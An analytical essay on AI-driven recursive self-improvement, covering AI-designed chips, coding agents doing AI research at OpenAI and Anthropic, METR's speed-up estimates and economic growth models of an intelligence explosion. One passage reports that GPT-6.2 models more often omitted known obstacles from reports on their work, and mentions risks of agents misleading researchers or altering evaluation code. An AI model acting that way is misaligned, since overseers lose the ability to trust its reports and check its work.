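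Cheng's experiments make it hard to argue that AlphaChip is better than well-tuned older methods in general. They don't rule out that it works better on TPUs, because Google has not released those designs and the network may have learned layout patterns that suit them. Google has billions of dollars at stake in its TPUs and little reason to use bad layouts, so its growing use of AlphaChip is evidence that AlphaChip works well on them. But that use does not show how much better the chips are than they would have been with the best alternative.

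AlphaChip is also only weakly recursive. It improves with practice, but it is a small, specialised network that trained on 16 GPUs in the published work, so it gains little from the TPUs it helps lay out.

### Language models that rewrite circuits

The strongest recent results come from language models working on the code that describes a chip's circuits. OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, which it unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026. OpenAI estimates in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that the models' changes cut logic cell area by about 13% in the unit that handles parallel tasks and 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says the changes worked in the manufactured chip.

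These savings apply to parts of the chip. If each of the two units filled a quarter of it, the whole chip would shrink by about 6%.

OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area over a heavily optimised design for AMD's leading graphics processor. It describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it sent for manufacture. This is more impressive than a gain on a new design like Jalapeño, because AMD's engineers had already spent years removing waste. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and 14% is the best case.

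Circuit design suits this kind of work because engineers have unusually good tools for checking it. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. Formal checking tools can instead prove that two versions of a small circuit give the same output for every input. OpenAI's model used Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour and to estimate its effect on speed, power and area. A proof here only has to show that a change is safe, because measurement can show whether it is useful. The Gödel machine needed a proof that a change was useful, which is far harder to get.

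Better models also seem to design better chips. OpenAI gave successive models two small open-source processors and asked for versions that execute more instructions per second. It checked the outputs in simulation and measured speed on programs the models had not seen. With similar budgets, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

All five models did better at designing a processor from written requirements than at improving the existing one. OpenAI suggests this was partly because the models could leave out features the test did not reward. The test also allowed designs up to 16 times the original area, which would be unacceptable in a commercial chip. The test is decent evidence that successive models are getting better at chip design, but weak evidence that a model could design a commercial processor alone.

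OpenAI says its models helped it take Jalapeño from design to production in nine months. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026) instead describes the nine months as the time from design to tape-out. Even that would be less than half the usual time, but nobody knows how much of the saving came from AI. Broadcom had long experience with similar chips, and a chip that only runs language models can be simpler than a general one. OpenAI was already using a model on the design in early 2025, more than a year before the unveiling, so the nine months do not cover the whole path to a working chip.

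Still, unlike AlphaChip, OpenAI's models helped to design a chip that can run their successors. Test samples of the chip, Jalapeño, have already run a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. HotHardware reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI graphics chip. If that holds, OpenAI could run about twice as many copies for the same money, though much of the saving presumably comes from specialising the chip rather than from AI's part in its design.

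### Ricursive Intelligence

Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. The company says it wants AI to design the chips that power the next generation of AI (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). Investors valued it at $4 billion within two months of its launch. According to etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, it is focusing on the steps after verification, from synthesis and layout to the final checks.

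In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Ricursive's founders say that engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately, while their system optimises the whole chip at once. They say the system can produce curved arrangements that people would be unlikely to try. Goldie spoke of designing a chip in a week, which would make it worth building specialised chips for much smaller markets.

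None of this is yet evidence of a better chip. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted in January 2026 that Ricursive had no commercial chip or public benchmarks. The company has since released a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a score of 80.5 on a coding test, slightly higher than a rival model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Coding ability probably helps with circuit design, but the founders have yet to publish the details they promised about their chip layouts.

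### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the feedback into three loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, AI improves chip technology, so the same number of factories can produce more powerful chips. In the third, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

They estimate how much each loop could increase effective compute, which counts savings from better software as extra computation. They also estimate the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, if AI did all the work in it and nothing, such as regulation, interfered.

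| Loop | Typical delay | Possible growth in effective compute | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model; much less for later adjustments | 10 trillion times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months; about 12 to make as many chips as already exist | A further million times | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000 times, or more with solar power from space | About 80% |

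According to these estimates, the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating. The reason is clearest for production, where twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, as long as materials last. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues cite historical data showing that the amount of calculation a dollar could buy doubled about five times whenever research inputs doubled. They expect a lower return from intellectual work alone, and from chips closer to physical limits. The percentages are informed guesses, and the historical return comes from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors.

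AI's contributions so far cover only part of the second loop. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, the loop also includes research on manufacturing methods and on the machines that make chips, and this research requires physical experiments. Specialists teach much of the knowledge to apprentices without writing it down, so a model has less text to learn from.

### How much time faster design saves

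The 12-month delay in the table begins only when a new design is ready to manufacture. Suppose the whole path from the start of a design to deployed chips takes 36 months, of which design takes 12. If AI halves the design stage, the path falls to 30 months, which is one sixth shorter. In general,

share of the path saved = design's share of the path × share of design time saved

| Design stage | Whole path | Complete rounds in 10 years, one after another |
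|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 4 |
| 1 week | About 24 months | 4, with a fifth almost finished |

Even Goldie's one-week design would therefore shorten the path by only a third. The saving is larger where design takes longer. With 24 months of design and 24 months of other work, halving the design stage would save a quarter of the total time.

Companies can release chips more often than this because they start one design before the last is finished. OpenAI reportedly plans Jalapeño's successor for 2028 and a new version every year after that. But overlapping designs doesn't make the feedback faster, because a model that needs a 2028 chip to run well can only help with designs still unfinished when that chip arrives. Ord adds that there are practical limits to how quickly one generation of chips can follow another, especially if the new generation needs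 a new manufacturing method.

### Wafers, memory and power

Chip companies also have to compete for factory capacity, which a faster design tool would not increase. The start-up Bolt Graphics switched on a test chip in October 2026 but does not expect volume production of its first graphics processor until 2028. Engadget's *Bolt Graphics powers on its first Zeus GPU* reports that the company chose a manufacturing process from 2020 to avoid competing for scarce wafers on newer ones.

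When wafers are the bottleneck, better designs still help. Making a chip 10% smaller fits about 11% more chips on each wafer, and a defect is also less likely to ruin a smaller chip. If the bottleneck is instead high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from three companies, smaller logic circuits don't let a company finish more AI chips, because each chip still needs its share of memory. Designers would then have to find ways to do more with less memory.

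Electricity supply limits how much computing new chips can do. According to The Tech Portal, OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy about 10 gigawatts of custom chips between 2026 and 2029, which would use roughly the output of ten large power stations. At a site with a fixed electricity supply, chips that do 10% more calculation per watt allow 10% more calculation in total. Going beyond that requires more power stations, grid connections and cooling, and using AI to design chips does not speed up their construction.

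Present gains from AI design are also small compared with the growth in chip production. Davidson and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months, as a rough guide to how fast the stock of chips grows. At that rate, a 14% gain in every chip would equal a little over two months of ordinary growth. A company would need several such gains a year to match what it gets by buying more chips, and it can build these gains into its chips only when it makes a new design.

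## AI systems doing AI research

Much of the work of finding better training methods is programming, and AI companies' own models now do a large part of it alongside human researchers. Those methods are then used to train the next models. This is the feedback loop with the fewest delays, because a company can use a better method as soon as its staff have tested it, while new chips take years to arrive.

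Most of the evidence about AI systems doing AI research comes from AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish. OpenAI has released the most detail about individual tasks. Anthropic has published less, but it let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks.

### OpenAI's task records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier reviewed the researchers' requests and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long each would have taken a person. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

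In November OpenAI followed this with an expanded report under the same title, which estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rate also varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task, so they may overlap.

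| Kind of work | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a researcher asks for equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring then grows to three-quarters of the requests, the rate rises to about 66%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could also hide improvement, because people tend to give harder jobs to an agent they have come to trust.

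How much time an agent saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. The researcher checks the agent's attempt and, if it failed, does the whole task by hand. On average this takes

checking time + (1 − success rate) × 3 hours

| Agent's success rate | With 30 minutes of checking | With 1 hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
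| 46% | 2.1 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |

At March's success rate and with an hour of checking, the agent would have wasted the researcher's time. At October's rate, it would save between 13% and 29% of that time. Doubling the success rate can therefore make a useless tool useful, but it doesn't come close to doubling the researcher's output. This calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure and salvages nothing from failed attempts. In practice, people miss some errors and reuse a good deal of partly correct code.

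The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records like these show much less ability than benchmarks do. He found that the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

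Part of this gap comes from how benchmark designers measure the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The rest probably arises because benchmark designers choose self-contained problems that a program can score, while real research is untidier. But 80% is a demanding standard, and an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

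### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents worth using. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of computation a day on them, at OpenAI's customer prices. By October this had risen to $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. iXBT reports that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

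OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten without agents is worth the same as a team of six with them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests only on stated preferences, and it may overstate the gain, because a team that loses 40% of its members usually loses less than 40% of its output. It is still far smaller than an 11-fold rise in agents' working time might suggest.

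One reason for the difference is that agents make few of the decisions. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of their output in the September report. According to iXBT, OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's two latest flagship models. So did researchers who worked on post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Those who worked on pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

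Staff also thought they were still better than the models at choosing which ideas to test. One pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all confident that this would last.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a model needs according to its dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches "High" for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with what they had in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

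OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length, lists the five tests OpenAI used, two in an initial stage and three in a second.

| Test | What the model has to do | What makes a good result |
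|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out why a past OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Finding the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for one of OpenAI's own chips | The same output as an existing program, in less time |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | Reaching a set prediction accuracy sooner |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task | A higher score within a fixed budget of time and compute |
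| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data | Better predictions on unseen examples than reference solutions |

The NanoGPT test is the most relevant to self-improving prediction. The goal is to reach a fixed loss in less training time, whereas Karpathy's autoresearch aims for a lower loss in a fixed time. Halving the training time on the same chips halves the compute used, which is a gain in predictive capacity as defined earlier. Mowshowitz calls the new model's result a huge jump and thinks it is typical of how quickly AI goes from being little help with a task to being very helpful.

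A model could score high on such a test without being able to invent new methods. Since 2024, programmers have competed in public to train a small, GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. A model that has read their published code could do very well on a similar task by combining known tricks. That would make it a useful engineer, which is roughly what the High threshold describes. But to advance the leading models, it would have to find unpublished tricks that still work at thousands of times the scale.

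All five tests also have a clear measure of success, such as time taken or a score on unseen data. None requires a model to decide what is worth studying. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests alone give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough alongside OpenAI's experience using the model. He also notes that some scores fell, and would like OpenAI to be more curious about why.

According to the card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In the earlier calculation, the researcher saves time only by checking the work quickly and catching every failure, and incomplete reports make both harder. The risks OpenAI analyzes include agents misleading researchers about experiments or altering the code that evaluates a model.

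### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that passed review and was merged into the company's systems in May, according to Business Standard. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic said these figures probably overstated the real gain.

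The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" grew even faster, from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The figure is based on who directs the work from day to day, and it doesn't measure how important the work was or whether people would have taken much longer to do it.

Anthropic has also had agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and defined what would count as a good answer, and the agents designed all the experiments. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, or perhaps 80 hours of combined work. The agents came close to a complete solution, but they worked for more than 800 hours combined, about ten times as long. Even so, this result is better evidence of research ability than lines of code are.

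### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing, and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

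The clearest public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

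METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this share very uncertain. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers, from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

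METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Anthropic may also have sped up because it was catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but the two companies' latest models are now about level. A company that is behind can see which approaches have worked for others. OpenAI, which was already ahead, recorded a much smaller change. On its own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the leading models since late 2024. Even this difference may not be real,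 because the two figures come from different versions of the index.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration. METR notes that it covers tasks that are easy to check, which are probably the ones AI improves at fastest, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Readers cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

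METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also challenged Anthropic, finding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that automated research by its models carried very little risk of catastrophe. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight than the companies' own figures, even though outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

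### Experiments outside the companies

METR has also run controlled experiments on programmers. In early 2025 it recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, which is a good reason to distrust the polls at Anthropic.

In February 2026, METR reported results from a second round of its study. Developers who had taken part in the first round now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Taken at face value, an 18% saving would let someone do about 1.2 times as much work in the same time.

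METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most. The participants also used models from 2025, which were much weaker than those Anthropic's staff had by late 2026. These experiments therefore don't give a good estimate of the present speed-up, though they do show how far people can misjudge it.

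Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They also thought it unclear how much AI was speeding up research. The leading companies don't systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

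### From more code to better models

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more productive researchers are when they produce eight times as much code. He concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though he did not expect an eightfold gain because writing code is only part of their job. He stressed that this was his own opinion, that some of his colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

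A simple version of his reasoning starts with a researcher who spends half the day coding and half on other work such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the output, because the other work still takes as long. As a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out, the amount of code could then only double too, unless the researcher wrote code that served no purpose. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that the proportions are flexible or that much of the extra code is of little use.

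Economists often describe flexible proportions with a formula like this:

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes each line of code is as useful as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has risen only fourfold and output has doubled. If three-quarters of the new total is padding, output has risen by a factor of about 1.4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on code quality, which is hard to measure.

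More productive researchers then need more computers to test their ideas. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. When OpenAI limited where staff could run Astra that month, the compute used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. This suggests that compute was scarce and that researchers had plenty of other experiments they had lacked the chips to run. If research depended equally on people's work and on compute, multiplying the work by 2.8 without adding compute would speed up research by about 1.7 times.

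Useful findings don't increase in proportion to the number of experiments. Suppose the values of possible ideas follow a normal distribution, and a laboratory adopts the best idea it tests. The best of ten ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so ten times as many experiments give an improvement only about 60% larger. If the hundred ideas come from a source whose average idea is one standard deviation worse, the best of them is no better than the best of the original ten. This is why it matters that researchers still think they choose ideas better than the models do.

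To be useful, a finding from a smaller model must still work in a full-sized one, alongside all the other changes. OpenAI notes that a failure at any stage of research can hold up the whole process. As agents take over the easier stages, people spend a growing share of their time on the stages agents do badly. Agents have made some stages much easier, and several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall. One team has stopped holding them. This removes a delay, but the number of tasks completed and the amount of code written don't measure how much sooner a better model arrives.

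### What would connect them

Log loss on unseen text measures prediction directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that all AI companies publish it under the name log-perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice between 2.1.

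The loss of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a flood of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, much as mathematical results did once the models were good enough. That may happen, but a reader or a proof checker can often verify a mathematical argument with little effort, whereas testing a new training method requires experiments that use a lot of compute.

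The loss alone also misses much of the improvement in a model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through post-training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons unless they measure bits per byte. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and reported a result of 0.819.

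Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more text. To separate the effect of better methods from that of scale, a company could train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using equal compute and data, and compare their losses on new text. It could compare post-training methods similarly by testing the models on new tasks. The differences would show how much the research had achieved, but not how much of that was due to AI.

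To measure how much AI agents speed up research, a company would need to randomly assign its research projects to teams with and without agents, and give them the same time and compute. Suppose the methods from teams without agents reach the old loss with 10% less compute, and the methods from teams with agents reach it with 20% less. Two successive 10% reductions come to 19%, so the agents would have roughly doubled the pace. The Decoder reports that METR considers such a controlled experiment hard to organise but extremely informative.

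In a milder version, some teams would use the newest agents and others would use agents from six months earlier. This would show whether better models speed up research more, as recursive improvement requires. Volunteers would also be easier to find, because no team would have to work without agents. Judging by their answers to OpenAI's survey, its researchers would find three months without agents about as bad as losing 40% of their team.

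## When feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself

AI agents could double the pace of AI research without making its progress self-sustaining. Each improvement in AI tends to make the next one harder to find, so progress keeps speeding up only if each improvement also adds enough research effort to outweigh the extra difficulty. Philosophers first argued about whether this would happen, and economists have since worked out conditions for it that people can compare with data.

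### Chalmers and Thorstad

Good's argument assumes that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing machines, a premise Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Chalmers found this plausible and suspected that the gains might be more than proportionate. He pointed out that fairly small differences in ability between people can lead to enormous differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, and an average person in his place would not have invented anything comparable.

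This example shows that a little extra ability can matter a lot at one moment, but not that it will matter as much at every later step. Turing worked before the basic ideas of computing had been discovered, and an equally clever person today would find them already known.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied it. He also argued that good ideas usually become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that hardware has physical limits. He noted that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power had brought only roughly linear improvement.

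Whether the improvement looks linear depends on the scale, as with Chollet's claim about science. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The feedback loop depends only on how much more research a better system does. Cunningham and colleagues note that changing the scale for capability changes the size of individual links in the loop but not their product.

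Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is stronger. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But progress in chips, like progress in Chollet's example of science, did little to supply more researchers, whereas better AI would add to research effort directly. Thorstad's demand for evidence is also fair, though self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker claim than the one he attacked. Progress could accelerate for a while and still stop far short of "orders of magnitude".

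### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that most models of AI research now use. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work obtained per unit of compute, and let *L* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way.

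The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, the same effort would always produce the same percentage improvement. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the percentage improvement from the same effort about 29% smaller.

With a fixed number of researchers, *A* keeps rising and growth keeps slowing. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by a rising population, which supplied ever more researchers. As Ord explains, recent work on AI replaces the growing population with growing software efficiency. If AI does all the research and *C* is the compute available to run it, then

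*L* = *C* × *A*

Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. If research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles *r* times for every doubling of cumulative effort. Progress accelerates on its own when *r* is above 1.

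Suppose efficiency has just doubled, so the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, *r* is 1.2, and keeping up the old pace takes 1.8 times the old research effort. The laboratory has twice the old effort, so progress speeds up. If λ is 0.35, *r* is 0.7, and keeping up the old pace takes 2.7 times the old effort, which is more than the laboratory has, so progress slows.

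Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, in which the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He thinks it may give a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### What crossing the threshold looks like

Suppose compute is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With β at 0.5, the equation gives these totals:

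| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 11.6 months | 12 months | 12.7 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 26 months | 30 months | 37 months |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| 20 | About a million times | 67 months | 120 months | 383 months |

In a laboratory where *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, while in a laboratory where *r* is 0.7, each takes about 11% more. After two doublings the laboratories are only about a month apart, and nobody measures efficiency precisely enough to detect the difference. The first laboratory completes 20 doublings in under six years, and the second takes 32.

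Crossing the threshold therefore does not have to look sudden. Models of the whole economy give a similar result. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* warns that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the effects may take many decades to appear.

As in Solomonoff's speed argument, the shrinking intervals have a finite sum, about 90 months for an *r* of 1.2. Ord treats the resulting infinity as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take over before then. But growth can accelerate without ever becoming infinite: if *A* improves at a rate of *A* × log *A*, it eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite on every date.

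### Measuring the returns

Nobody can observe λ and β directly for AI research. But over a period of steady growth,

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69. If efficiency and research effort both double every year, *r* is 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several published estimates made this way:

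| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would accelerate if AI already did all the research. Their range implies that it would accelerate or, at the low end, hold steady.

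These estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and computing power was also growing. If larger computers made some of the discoveries possible, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and *r* would be lower with compute fixed.

### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, under this equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and for the same reason doubts that many copies of a limited AI can replace a more capable one.

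His model instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform. He finds that acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and that extra speed in one cannot make up for slowness in the other.

Suppose AI becomes extremely efficient but people still have to do 10% of the work. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, output can't exceed ten times what the people could produce alone. The limit rises to 20 times if the human share falls to 5%, so AI has to become capable of more of the work for the limit to keep rising.

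Suppose AI becomes more capable but no more efficient. A laboratory has ten human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 90. If AI learns to do twice as many tasks, the laboratory can spread the same compute over more of them, but it still has only 100 researchers' worth of effort. When the number of chips is fixed, an AI workforce can grow only if its software becomes more efficient.

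Tadepalli calculates separate returns for each kind of progress. Efficiency returns are the *r* already described. Capability returns are

rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At 0 the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, which become more flexible as σ rises. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a figure from a model of how AI would affect the economy. Progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above 1.

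### How Tadepalli measured capability

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon" instead. This is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would not grow in a feedback loop running on fixed hardware.

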